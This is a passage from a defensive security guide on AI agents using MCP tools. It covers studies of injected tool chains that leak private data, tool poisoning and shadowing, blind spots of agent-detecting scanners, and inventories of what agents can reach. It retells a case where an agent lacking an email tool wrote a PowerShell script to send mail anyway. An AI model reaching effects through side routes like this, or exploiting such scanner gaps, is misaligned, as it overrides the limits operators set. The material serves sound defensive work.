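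Two methods give more detail than a list of three abilities. Acharya and Gupta propose a table that allows, denies or flags each ordered pair of tools within one run. Denying `create_invitation` after `lookup_customer` would close the path to the stranger, but it would also prevent the agent from looking up a customer before booking a visit. Invariant Labs' toxic flow analysis instead builds a graph of possible tool sequences. It marks how far each tool can be trusted, how sensitive its data are and whether it can send data out, then scores the sequences that could cause a leak. *Agent Scan*, from Invariant Labs' parent company Snyk, collects tool descriptions from the servers listed in an agent's configuration files.

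### How many real tools could form such a path

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) searched public MCP servers for the parts of these paths. They collected 12,230 tools on 1,360 servers from two hosting platforms and one open-source list. They included only servers that could start directly through the launchers npx or uvx, so the sample underrepresents remote and private servers.

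The researchers sorted tools into three classes that closely match the trifecta. External ingestion tools fetch text that an attacker might control, privacy access tools read sensitive data, and network access tools send text to outside destinations. A language model labelled each tool from its description and schema, with the server's other tools as context. Three people then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This left 5,666 tools that looked risky.

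The team ran the tools in Cursor to test whether they worked that way. Where possible, it planted recognisable fake secrets and controlled web pages, then checked the records for signs that a tool had read or sent them. A language model made the first assessment, and three people again checked it. The tests confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%).

The confirmed share is probably too low for this collection, because some of the other tools among the 5,666 may also be unsafe. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the team could not readily obtain, and others needed complex software or failed to run.

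| Class | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|
| External ingestion | 487 |
| Privacy access | 406 |
| Network access | 190 |

Only 19 of the 1,062 tools belong to more than one class, and only two belong to all three. A reviewer who checked each tool separately for the full combination would therefore have passed all but two. Taking one tool from each class gives more than 37 million possible combinations. Most have never run together, and many would probably fail, but there are too many for a list of known bad combinations to keep up.

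Zhao and colleagues built ten such chains from popular tools and tried each ten times, with Cursor set to run tools automatically. Nine chains leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email. The one that always failed combined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest the model was unlikely to combine tools with so little in common.

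A reachability check would flag all ten chains, including the one that never worked. It doesn't measure how likely a leak is, which depends heavily on the model. In a separate test of the web-page, file and email chain, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in most of theirs. These are 2025 models, and the attacks used three fixed prompt styles. Attackers who adapt do better. According to Willison, the 2025 paper *The Attacker Moves Second* broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. A more resistant model can be expected to leak less often, but that doesn't justify removing the forbidden path from the analysis.

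### What software can decide

Acharya and Gupta define a property called data confinement. They divide servers and tools into trust domains, groups that share one trust policy, and give data and domains security levels such as public and restricted. Data confinement holds if data never passes to a domain with a lower level than the data's, unless somebody has explicitly authorised that transfer.

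The paper's theorem states that data confinement is decidable when there are finitely many trust domains and security levels, meaning that a program can always finish with a correct yes or no. The paper supports this with one sentence, which names the construction of combining a map of everything the system can do with a map of the permitted flows. Each state of the combined map records what has happened so far and the level of the data involved. The program searches all reachable states for a forbidden transfer, and the search must end because there are finitely many states.

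This search also requires the system's own states to be finite, a condition the theorem doesn't state. Those states include everything each agent knows, so their number can grow without limit as a conversation continues. Someone must first reduce the conversation to the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether a stranger's text is present and whether the agent has read the record. For the support agent, four yes/no questions would give at most 16 states.

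The answer also depends on the labels. A single "restricted" level can't distinguish a customer's own record from another customer's, so it can't express the support agent's property. A reviewer could give every customer a separate level or, more simply, analyse one ticket at a time with two possible recipients, "this customer" and "anyone else". The reply to the customer then needs an explicit authorisation, because it takes restricted data outside the company. If that authorisation is too broad, the program will correctly report that the system follows its policy, even though the system is unsafe.

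A language model can summarise, translate or encode a record, and Acharya and Gupta list tracking data through such changes as an open problem. The cautious solution is to treat everything the model writes after reading the record as restricted. But then the support agent couldn't send even a harmless appointment time to the calendar service without authorisation, which is the kind of excessive blocking Hegelich and colleagues measured.

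The paper does not implement its proposed system, and its theorem does not cover attacks on the model's internal reasoning. It also lists as unsolved how to prove that separately secure MCP tools remain secure together. The method's result applies to one complete configuration, and adding a server creates a new one.

### When a new description changes the use of old tools

A tool's description can change what an agent does even if the model never calls the tool, as when the description of the addition tool in Invariant Labs' experiment led the agent to redirect email. The rules so far don't cover this because they treat a new tool only as something the agent can call.

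For the support agent, that would not add a new path between existing tools, because the analysis already assumed that the model might make any call, and strangers' text already reached it through tickets. It would matter for an agent whose approval depends on reading only trusted material. Suppose an internal coding agent can change production systems but reads only the company's own files, so it has Meta's properties [B] and [C] but not [A]. Connecting an outside server gives it [A] as well, even if the server only adds numbers, because a stranger now writes part of the agent's context. A reviewer should therefore give every outside server an extra rule that has no preconditions and puts untrusted text in the model's context.

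The rules also need to identify each tool by both server and name. Acharya and Gupta describe tool shadowing, in which a malicious server offers a tool with the same name as a trusted one, or a similar description, and receives calls intended for the trusted tool. If a new server offered its own `lookup_customer`, the old rule would still be correct for the old tool, but some calls might go to the new one.

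A label meant to discourage agents from using one tool can also reduce their use of another. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) tested a strong label against a malicious tool when a harmless tool could do the same work. In 180 runs, use of the malicious tool fell from 82.2% to 2.2%, but use of the harmless one also fell, from 82.8% to 38.3%. The number of runs that used neither rose from 30 to 111. Many agents turned to the shell, a general command line that can do far more than either tool. Task completion fell only from 100% to 96.1%, so an operator who tracked only task completion could easily have missed the change. The effect varied by model and runtime, and in some combinations the agent always switched to the harmless tool.

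Reachability can't detect a shift like this, because the tools can do only what they could do before. That matters for properties that depend on how the model usually behaves. Suppose the support company instructs the agent to check a customer's warranty before booking a repair. A new calendar description with an instruction to book quickly could make the agent skip the check without adding anything to its reach. If the company needs the check every time, the booking server should refuse to book any visit until the check is complete. The warranty check then becomes a need in the tool's rule, and the model can't bypass it because of a tool description.

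## List everything the agent can reach

The reachability check covers only the rules that someone has written. If the reviewer doesn't know that an agent can send email through a script, there will be no rule for it, and the software will report that the property holds. The operator therefore needs an inventory of what the agent can reach. No method produces a complete inventory, but the operator can estimate where the gaps are and how large they are.

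### Three lists

An inventory should list declared tools, permissions and reachable effects separately. Declared tools are those the runtime offers to the model. Permissions are the rights of every account, token and key that the agent or its tools can use, plus the network addresses they may contact. Reachable effects are everything the agent could make happen. The three lists differ for the support agent's `lookup_customer`.

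| List | Entry for `lookup_customer` | Where the operator finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | Returns the record of the customer who opened the ticket | The tool definition |
| Permitted | The database account can read every customer's record | The database's own list of rights |
| Reachable | One customer's record, as long as the server rejects other ticket numbers | The server's code, and tests of it |

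The security property concerns reachable effects, and no single system lists them. The operator can still set limits on them. Whatever the agent has already done, it could reach. And unless some software fails to enforce its rules, the agent can't do more than its permissions allow. Each of these lists is therefore contained in the next:

observed effects ⊆ reachable effects ⊆ permitted effects.

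The reviewer can get the observed effects from logs and the permitted ones from identity systems and network rules. If the property would hold with the agent using every permission, the reviewer needs no further detail. Otherwise, as with `lookup_customer`, the reviewer has to identify the check that stops the agent from using its remaining permissions and record that check in the baseline. The declared tools have no fixed place in this chain, because an agent can have effects that aren't in any tool definition.

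### Where to look

The runtime's configuration files are a natural place to start. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists the files in the user's profile where Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Codex, VS Code and Cursor each keep their MCP servers. Many programs also read a second file inside each project, which the paper's detector did not check. A configuration file shows which servers the runtime would start, but not which tools they offer.

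To get the tool definitions, the operator needs each server's response to `tools/list`, since the public registry does not hold them. These responses are the best record of the declared tools, but they cover only the servers the operator already knows about, as they appear to one user at one moment.

A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that can inspect, allow or block calls. Its logs can reveal unregistered servers, but not tools that no agent has called yet. Many local servers are also missing from the logs, because the runtime often starts them as processes on the same machine and exchanges messages with them directly instead of over the network.

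Identity systems list accounts, their permissions (including unused ones) and grants made through OAuth, the standard by which a user lets one application act on an account in another. They miss keys pasted into files and accounts that employees opened privately. They can also list an agent's permissions under another name. In a survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, most respondents said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. A search for accounts with "agent" in the name would miss that access. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) found that 21% of organisations used shared credentials or broad service accounts for their agents. The records of a shared account may not show which agent used it.

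Network rules limit where data can go, whichever program sends it, but they are coarse. A rule that allows connections to an email provider usually allows messages to anyone. Traffic logs are less helpful for finding agents. Canale and Soulis point out that a log shows a connection to a model provider but not the program that made it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same. The logs may also miss laptops outside the office, and they don't record a model that runs on the laptop itself. Microsoft's service for discovering cloud applications compares traffic with a catalogue of more than 31,000 products and can't find anything outside that catalogue.

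### What a device scan can see

Software on the device can link a program to its network traffic, settings and user. Ordinary software inventories list installed products, so they miss a script of a few dozen lines that calls a model and runs commands. Canale and Soulis wrote Agent Detector, an open-source Windows scanner, to find such scripts as well. It checks running programs, open connections, configuration files and installed software against a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for language-model services.

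Agent Detector was tested five times on one computer with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts as the agents but connected to an ordinary service instead of a model. Two simple rules that looked only for a secure connection and a command shell flagged all three, as well as a routine package installation. Agent Detector flagged no harmless workload and found each of the 12 agents in most runs.

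These results overstate how well the scanner would do in ordinary use, because the scans began seconds after each agent started, and Canale and Soulis had already corrected the scanner after seeing it fail on some of the same cases. Their tests of timing are a better guide. They scanned an agent that connected only now and then 40 times at random intervals, and the scanner reported it 15 times. At that rate, five scans at random moments would all miss a working agent about 10% of the time. A regular schedule can do worse. In one set of runs, the scans kept falling at the same point in the agent's cycle and missed it all five times. Operators should therefore vary the time of each scan.

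The scanner also identifies some model services by the names that Windows has recently looked up, which Windows discards within minutes. In the tests, the scanner could not identify any connection to such a service after 295 seconds, even though the agents stayed connected. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open. The scanner never found an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside WSL 2 (a Linux virtual machine within Windows), or one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

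Canale and Soulis recommend that each scan report list its blind spots, so that nobody mistakes an empty result for proof that a machine has no agents. That list can also be wrong. For example, they first blamed one gap on missing administrator rights, but a scan with those rights had the same gap, and they then discovered that the scanner was looking up names incorrectly.

### Shells, browsers and code execution

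The schema of an ordinary tool limits what the tool can do. For example, `reply_to_customer` takes a ticket number and a message, and the server's code determines the rest. A shell takes any command, so its schema is almost useless for working out what it can reach. That depends on the operating-system account it runs under, the files that account can read, the keys stored in those files, the installed programs and the addresses that the network allows.

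A reviewer should therefore list what surrounds the agent instead of the commands it could run. Under the previous section's rules, a shell has no prerequisites and gives the agent everything the shell's account can reach. Each key in a readable file adds whatever that key opens, so a forgotten cloud key in the folder puts the cloud account on the agent's list.

What a tool that runs Python can reach depends on where it runs. In a container with no credentials and no network access, it can calculate but can't send anything out. On a developer's laptop, a tool with an identical definition may be able to read private code and publish it. For a browser, the important entries are the sites where it is logged in and the passwords it has saved. A browser with a new profile can reach much less than the one an employee uses every day.

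Shrinking the agent's environment is usually easier than describing it. Nobody can list everything a shell could do on a laptop that an employee has used for three years, but the list for a container with one folder and permission to contact two named hosts fits on a page.

### Other routes to the same service

Ben Greenberg's *Your Agent Has a Side Door* retells a story from Michael Forrester of the consulting company Accenture. An employee wanted an agent to send email, but the company had not given the agent an email tool. The agent wrote a script in PowerShell, the Windows command language, and sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access. Forrester did not consider this a security violation, because the agent had used only what was already on an approved machine.

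Greenberg advises starting from an action, such as sending email, and listing every way the agent could perform it. Besides the MCP tool, these might include a script that controls a local mail program, a browser with an open webmail session, and an access token that allows sending mail. For each route, the reviewer records whose identity the agent uses with the mail service. The MCP tool may use an account with narrow rights, while the script and the browser have all the employee's rights. A gateway controls only the MCP route, since the others don't pass through it.

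If the support company removes the calendar server but has meanwhile given the agent a shell on a machine with a working mail program, the agent can still write to strangers, even though `create_invitation` is gone from the tool list. The company can conclude that removing a tool has prevented an effect only if the inventory shows no other way for the agent to produce it.

### Tool lists that differ by user

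The software company BigCommerce generates its tool list anew for each `tools/list` request. According to its *Agent Behavior for Tool Resynchronization*, the list depends on who has logged in, their role, the server's configuration and feature flags, which are switches that turn a function on for some users. The server doesn't notify agents when a flag or the configuration changes. An agent that calls a removed tool gets an error, but it won't learn of a new tool until it requests the list again.

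A reviewer should request the list with the agent's own token, once for each role the agent can act in. This is harder when flags also change the list, because three roles and five independent on/off flags could produce up to 3 × 2⁵ = 96 different lists, and an outside customer may not know that the flags exist.

For a "never" property, the reviewer can combine all the known tool lists and check the combined list. Each user's list is part of the combined one, and removing tools can't let the agent reach more, so a property that holds for the combined list holds for every user. This check may raise false alarms about combinations of tools that no user has. If two users get different tool definitions under the same name, the combined list must include both.

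BigCommerce also says the July 2026 version of the MCP specification now lets a server mark how long its list stays fresh and whether a runtime may reuse one user's list for another user. The server sets these marks itself, so a runtime can rely on them only if the supplier is honest.

### Servers that nobody recorded

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) uses the term "shadow MCP servers" for servers that are unauthorised, unmonitored or hidden. Many are set up innocently, for example by a developer who adds a server to a configuration file without telling anyone. Others belong to attackers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes an attacker who runs a server in a container alongside a legitimate program. MCP does not require anyone to register or audit servers, so either kind can run unnoticed for a long time.

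MCP servers are probably common on developers' machines. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor that measured nearly 10,000 developer environments and found that 50.8% of developers had at least one. Some of these servers were not in the central inventory.

A company can ask its staff to register servers, or it can make registration a condition of use. AWS's *Tool integration and management practices* places both approaches on a five-level scale. At the second level, a registry lists tools with their owners and versions, but the company enforces it loosely. At the fourth, no tool may enter production without registration. A voluntary registry will miss any server that people forget to enter. If a gateway refuses unregistered servers, the registry will include every server reached through it, but the company still has to scan devices to find local servers.

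### Skills and scripts

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a standard record for each skill, containing its name, version, fingerprint, declared permissions, the other skills it depends on and any known flaws. The declared permissions may not cover everything the skill can do. If the record lists only permission to read PDF files but the agent runs the skill's script in an ordinary shell, the script can do whatever the shell's account can do.

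The inventory should list scripts even where the entry for an unrestricted shell already covers everything they can reach. A script gives an agent with that shell no new permissions, but it can make a harmful effect much more likely because the agent no longer has to work out the steps itself. An agent can also write new scripts faster than anyone records them.

Canale and Soulis use a simple model to show how this could get out of hand. Let Xₜ be the number of unapproved scripts and tools in month t, and Aₜ the number of employees who use unapproved agents. Each of these employees adds ρ items a month, and the organisation retires a share δ of the existing ones. A fraction φ of the items can create others without human help, at a rate of σ a month each. Then

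Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ.

If σφ is larger than δ, the number grows exponentially, however few employees use agents. Nobody appears to have measured σ, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, so the model is not evidence that any organisation has reached this point. It does show that discovery matters, because the organisation can retire only what it has found, apart from items that people abandon.

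### Calls to other agents

An agent can often ask another agent to do something, through an ordinary tool or a protocol made for the purpose. Suppose the support agent gets a harmless-looking tool called `ask_billing`, which takes a question and returns an answer. If the billing agent can email any address, an injected instruction could lead the support agent to include a customer's record in its question and ask the billing agent to email a copy to a stranger.

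To be cautious, the reviewer should assume that any agent that can send text to `ask_billing` can reach everything the billing agent can. If the billing agent can also call the support agent, both can reach the same things, and the reviewer should analyse them as one. The reviewer may leave out an effect only if something other than the billing agent's model prevents it, such as a mail server that rejects outside addresses for these requests.

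The support agent's inventory therefore needs to link to the billing agent's inventory and name the billing agent's owner. When the billing team adds a tool, the support agent's reach may grow even though its own tools, credentials and settings haven't changed. The billing agent's inventory also has to link back to the support agent's, because the billing team can't warn the owners of agents it doesn't know about.

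### How many organisations know what they have

Surveys suggest that most organisations have incomplete inventories, though companies that sell inventory or access-control products paid for much of this research. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, collected 418 responses from IT and security staff in January 2026. Of these, 68% reported high confidence in their view of their AI agents, and 82% reported discovering a previously unknown agent in the past year, so at least half must have reported both. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, financed the survey and helped write the questions.

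The association's headline that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents" slightly overstates the survey answers, because the respondents had already found those agents. An organisation that searches well will also find more of them than one that never looks. The figure is good evidence that inventories had been incomplete, but it doesn't show how incomplete they still are.

Okta, which sells identity software, asked 306 security executives questions that roughly match the three lists. Only 47% were confident they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what those agents access, and 45% that they could authorise what individual agents do. Fewer than 30% agreed strongly. A third of the respondents were in the UK and a quarter in Japan, so these are not worldwide averages.

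Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the software company AvePoint commissioned, found that 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. That is far lower than Okta's figures would suggest, but having some account of unsanctioned agents is easier than being confident of having found them all.

Scans avoid the problem of misplaced confidence but have other limitations. Snyk, which sells security scanning, examined more than 3,000 enterprise accounts. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) reports that Snyk detected about three times as many AI components as lists of models alone would indicate. The extra components included agents, MCP servers, tools and datasets. A list of models is therefore a poor inventory of an agent, though owners may have known about the extra components and recorded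 them elsewhere.

### Estimating what is still missing

An operator can estimate the size of the gap by comparing two searches, as ecologists do when they count animals by capture-recapture. If a device scan finds 40 MCP servers and the gateway logs show 30, with 20 in both, the two searches have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different servers.

The logs contain 20 of the 40 servers that the scan found, or half. If the logs contain half of all servers, and they contain 30, there must be about 60. In general, if the searches find n₁ and n₂ servers and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

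N = n₁n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

About ten servers are probably still missing. With numbers this small, chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a range of roughly 50 to 70 would be reasonable.

The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that the logs are just as likely to contain a server the scan missed as one it found. This usually makes the estimate too low, because a popular server on a company laptop is easy for both methods to find, while one on a contractor's own machine is hard for both. If the logs contain half of the servers the scan found but only a quarter of those it missed, the ten servers that appear only in the logs are a quarter of the 40 that the scan missed, and the true total is 80.

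Servers that neither method can detect are a bigger problem, because they don't affect the calculation at all. If another 40 servers run inside virtual machines that the scanner can't inspect and never use the gateway, the counts remain 40, 30 and 20, and the estimate remains 60. The result is therefore an estimate only of the servers that at least one method could have found, and it is probably low even for those.

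The estimate can also be too high. Remote servers tend to appear in gateway logs and local ones in device scans, which reduces the overlap. Comparing the searches only for servers that both could have detected, over the same period, corrects this. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If five of the 20 shared servers have different names in the two lists and nobody notices, the overlap falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 80.

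### What bills of materials record and omit

Part of the inventory may already exist as a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations updated their SBOM guidance in July 2026. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out 17 data fields, including each component's producer, version, dependencies and fingerprint. An SBOM should cover indirect dependencies, and each new software version should have its own SBOM.

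An SBOM for the calendar server would therefore help an operator find out whether the server contains a poisoned library. But none of the 17 fields records what the server's account may do or which addresses it can contact. If an administrator gave the account access to every employee's calendar, the SBOM would not change. The guidance adds no fields specific to AI systems. It also leaves out ways of checking that an SBOM is complete, as TechInformed's *SBOM Guidance Adds Detail but No Test for Missing Components* reports. CISA acknowledges that frequent changes make SBOMs harder to apply to cloud services, and a remote MCP server is usually a cloud service.

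In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 (2026) countries published separate minimum elements for AI systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the document warns that such a list is "not sufficient" to secure a supply chain and should feed other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the document to be revised as AI develops.

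Most SBOMs use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX 1.7, which became an Ecma International standard in December 2025, can describe services and machine-learning models as well as software. Version 2.0, announced for autumn 2026, is planned to add fields for what an agent may do, what it has done and what it can access. SPDX's developers released a test version of version 3.1 in January 2026. A conference abstract in Calendify's *SBOMS and supply chains* lists new SPDX entries for AI agents and prompts, but features may change before the final release (SPDX, 2026).

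Better fields will make inventories easier to exchange, but someone still has to find out what to put in them. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes recording what each tool's definition lets the agent do, including which parameters are risky and whether the tool brings data in or sends it out. For `create_invitation`, this record would show that the agent can choose any address, which an ordinary SBOM leaves out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would also include system prompts and the starting contents of the agent's memory, because these affect its behaviour but aren't part of any software package.

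### A minimum record

A short record that somebody keeps up to date is more useful than a full but outdated one. The minimum record for the support company's calendar tool could look like this.

| Field | Entry for `create_invitation` |
|---|---|
| Agents that can use it | The support agent |
| Location | The full configuration entry and the host that it leads to |
| Declared | The complete definition, as the server returns it for the agent's own token |
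| Permitted | The server's account can send to any email address and read the repair calendar |
| Reachable | Any text in the agent's context can go to any email address |
| Code | The package version, its fingerprint and its SBOM, or "unknown" if another company runs the server |
| Who can change it | The calendar supplier and two administrators at the support company |
| Owner | A named person in customer support |
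| Date and method | Day 40, by direct request to the server and an export of the account's rights |
| Evidence | The saved answer, the export and the result of a test invitation to an outside address |
| Not checked | Whether the agent can reach the same calendar through another route |

The owner should be a person who can explain why the agent needs the tool and can remove it when the agent no longer does. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and agents that nobody retires may keep their credentials. The date matters most for permissions, because an export from day 40 doesn't show what the agent's permissions are on day 60.

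The last field helps prevent readers from mistaking missing information for a finding that nothing exists. CISA asks the author of an SBOM to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld, and an agent's inventory should be similarly explicit about gaps. If the field for other routes is blank, a later reviewer can't tell whether somebody searched and found none or never searched.

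## Estimate how often the tools will change

The support company's inventory was correct on day 40. To decide how often to check it, the company needs at least a rough estimate of how often its suppliers change things. The best figures come from two studies of the official MCP registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked the registry's records for almost three months. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the successive versions of every server listed there.

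Both studies measured registry records, not live tools. A record gives the server's name and version, a description of at most 100 characters, and the packages or remote addresses used to run it. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of 72,606 version records, because the registry's format has no place for them. The calendar supplier could therefore rewrite the description of `create_invitation`, which the model reads, without changing the registry record.

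### About 12% of records change in a month

Between 30 April and 28 July 2026, Bharti's system copied the registry every four hours and kept each copy that differed from the last, 120 in all. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in that time. For every server in every kept copy, Bharti computed one fingerprint of the whole record and another of the description alone. The study then counted how many of the servers present on a given date had a different fingerprint at any time in the following 30, 60 or 89 days.

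| Period | Records that changed | Prediction from compounding the daily rate | Descriptions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 35.8% | 3.3% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 58.7% | 5.5% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 73.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure is the most reliable because three groups of servers, measured over 30-day periods that did not overlap, gave similar results of 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figure is less reliable because it comes only from the earliest starting dates, when the registry was much smaller.

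Bharti saw no change in the records of about three-quarters of servers, though many of these joined partway through the study and were observed for less time. The study also covers a single registry during very fast growth, so 12% a month is a reasonable first assumption for an operator, but the rate may differ in other registries or periods.

### Why compounding the daily rate fails

On a typical day, 1.47% of records changed. The obvious way to turn this into a monthly figure is to multiply the daily chance of staying the same by itself 30 times:

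1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%.

That is three times the share that Bharti measured. The formula assumes that every server is equally likely to change each day, whatever it did before. Suppose that two servers out of 100 change every day and the other 98 never change. The daily rate is 2%, so the formula predicts that 45% of the servers will have changed after 30 days, when only 2% will have.

The registry is a milder version of this example. The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, and 350 servers changed ten times or more. There were 15,805 changes across 4,652 servers. Anyone with a change log can compare these two totals for their own servers. If changes far outnumber changed servers, compounding will give too high a figure.

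Publication dates can lead to the same mistake. At the end of Bharti's study, 36.7% of servers had a current version less than 30 days old. That figure includes servers that had only just joined, so it doesn't measure the share that changed in a month. To measure that, the operator should compare the same servers on two dates.

The share of servers that changed is also the wrong number for planning reviews, because it counts a server once however often it changes and leaves out new servers. In the first version of the paper, Bharti used that share to estimate about 20 description changes a day across the registry. For the corrected version, Bharti counted the changes directly and found 38.7 a day. Operators should use a count of changes to estimate how many will need a review, and the share to judge whether an approval still matches its record.

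### What suppliers change

Kraishan used one snapshot from August 2026, with 21,643 servers and a version history going back to September 2025. The Model Context Protocol project does not let publishers alter a version's metadata after publication, so a changed record appears as a new version. In the snapshot, 8,900 servers had more than one version.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers with several versions | Share of all 21,643 servers |
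|---|---|---|
| Any change to description, packages or remote addresses | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| "Silent" change | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Rewritten description | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Added package | 11.1% | 4.6% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The last column counts servers with only one version as unchanged. Kraishan calls a change silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. The word sounds more alarming than it should, because it covers every rewritten description, even a corrected spelling mistake. The change still comes with a new version in the registry, so mainly operators who look only at the name would miss it.

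The 370 servers that moved to another host deserve more attention because the agent's data and access tokens also go to the new host. Kraishan expects most of these moves were routine migrations, but a registry record doesn't show whether a move was a migration or a takeover.

Remote MCP endpoints seem to change address infrequently in any one month. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed 1,000 randomly chosen remote registry entries from 24 October to 24 November 2026. Of these, 984 still listed the same address, six listed a different one, one no longer listed a usable address, and nine had left the registry. One of the six new addresses only added a parameter to the old one.

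Servers change most when they are new. Bharti followed 5,594 servers for ten weeks after they joined the registry. They changed 20.2 times per 1,000 server-days (a server-day is one server observed for one day) in the first week and 6.9 times in the tenth. In Kraishan's data, the median time to the first change was zero days, but this excludes servers that never changed. The time is also presumably measured from when the supplier first published the server, because the registry holds no installation dates. The median therefore doesn't support Kraishan's conclusion that a user's review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed the same day. A company that installs a server six months after publication has missed the period when it changes most.

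### Do servers that change have more flaws?

Kraishan also fetched the public source code of 14,353 servers and searched it for patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness, such as accepting requests from anyone. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. If 10% of the other servers had a serious finding, for example, about 25% of those with a silent change would have one, making them about 2.5 times as likely to.

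Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% to be real. The share was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version but only 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the server. Correcting for these errors lowers the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. The odds ratio uses the uncorrected findings.

Kraishan suggests that careless development may explain both the changes and the findings, but project size could too. Larger projects had more scanner findings and may also publish more versions, and the ratio of 2.96 does not adjust for size. A silent change is therefore only weak evidence that a server is unsafe, but it is easy to detect and is a reason to check the server sooner.

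The scanner found no tool poisoning, in which a tool's definition hides instructions to the model, as in Invariant Labs' experiments. From zero cases in 14,353 servers, Kraishan calculates an upper limit of 0.027% on its prevalence. This limit looks too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories it searched. The same formula applied to those 4,238 repositories gives about 0.09%. Both limits cover only instructions that the scanner's patterns would recognise, and a remote server can send definitions that differ from its public code. Obvious poisoning seems rare in published source code, but the result is little evidence of how often rug pulls happen.

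### Why 12% and 51% can both be right

Bharti's 12% is a share of all the servers listed on a given date. It covers one month, and any change to the record counts, including a new version number. Kraishan's 51% covers up to eleven months but includes only servers with several versions, and a new version number doesn't count unless something else of interest also changed. Leaving out servers with only one version raises the percentage, because their records cannot have changed.

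Counting all 21,643 servers brings Kraishan's figure down to 21%. This is close to Bharti's 19.1% for 89 days, but that is partly a coincidence, because Kraishan covered a longer period and fewer kinds of change. Descriptions are a better comparison because both studies counted any rewriting of them. Bharti found that descriptions changed on 6.9% of servers within 89 days, which is reasonably consistent with the 15.0% in Kraishan's data, which cover up to eleven months.

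*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a much higher figure, which does not belong in the comparison. Its count of confirmed MCP servers on the internet fell by 41.6% between two searches 72 hours apart, which the paper attributes to turnover. But each search looked for servers afresh instead of following a fixed group, so nobody can tell how much of the fall came from servers that had changed or closed and how much from servers the second search missed.

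For planning, Bharti's figure is the better estimate of how likely a record is to change next month. Kraishan's data are more useful for deciding what to compare, because they distinguish a new description from a new host.

### From one server to twenty

Suppose a company uses 20 servers, and each has an 11.9% chance of a changed record in a month. If the servers change independently, the chance that at least one record changes is

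1 − (1 − 0.119)²⁰ = 92%.

This calculation avoids the compounding error because it multiplies across 20 different servers, not across 30 days for the same server. On average, 2.4 of the 20 records will change. For descriptions alone, at 3.3% a month, the chance of at least one change is about 49%.

Real servers are not fully independent, because they share suppliers and hosts. In Bharti's data, ten publishers made 17.7% of all changes. In Wang and colleagues' sample, support for a newer version of MCP became visible in 27 entries within a month, 16 of them under one domain. In the same month, 47 entries on another host stopped accepting secure connections.

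If the company's 20 servers came from four suppliers, and each supplier always changed its five servers together, the chance of at least one change in a month would fall to 40%. The average would still be 2.4 changed records a month, but they would arrive five at a time, so reviewers should expect some months with no changes and others with several at once.

A month without changes is also weak evidence that a company's servers are unusually stable. If five servers changed independently at Bharti's rate, 53% of months would pass without any change. Even with 20 servers, about 8% would.

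### Live tools may change more often than their records

Many registry records do not lead to a working server. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen npm servers once each, without credentials or repairs, and only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with the test program. Some records that never change probably belong to abandoned servers. A company uses working servers, which their suppliers are more likely to be updating, so the registry-wide rate of change may be too low an estimate for the company's own servers.

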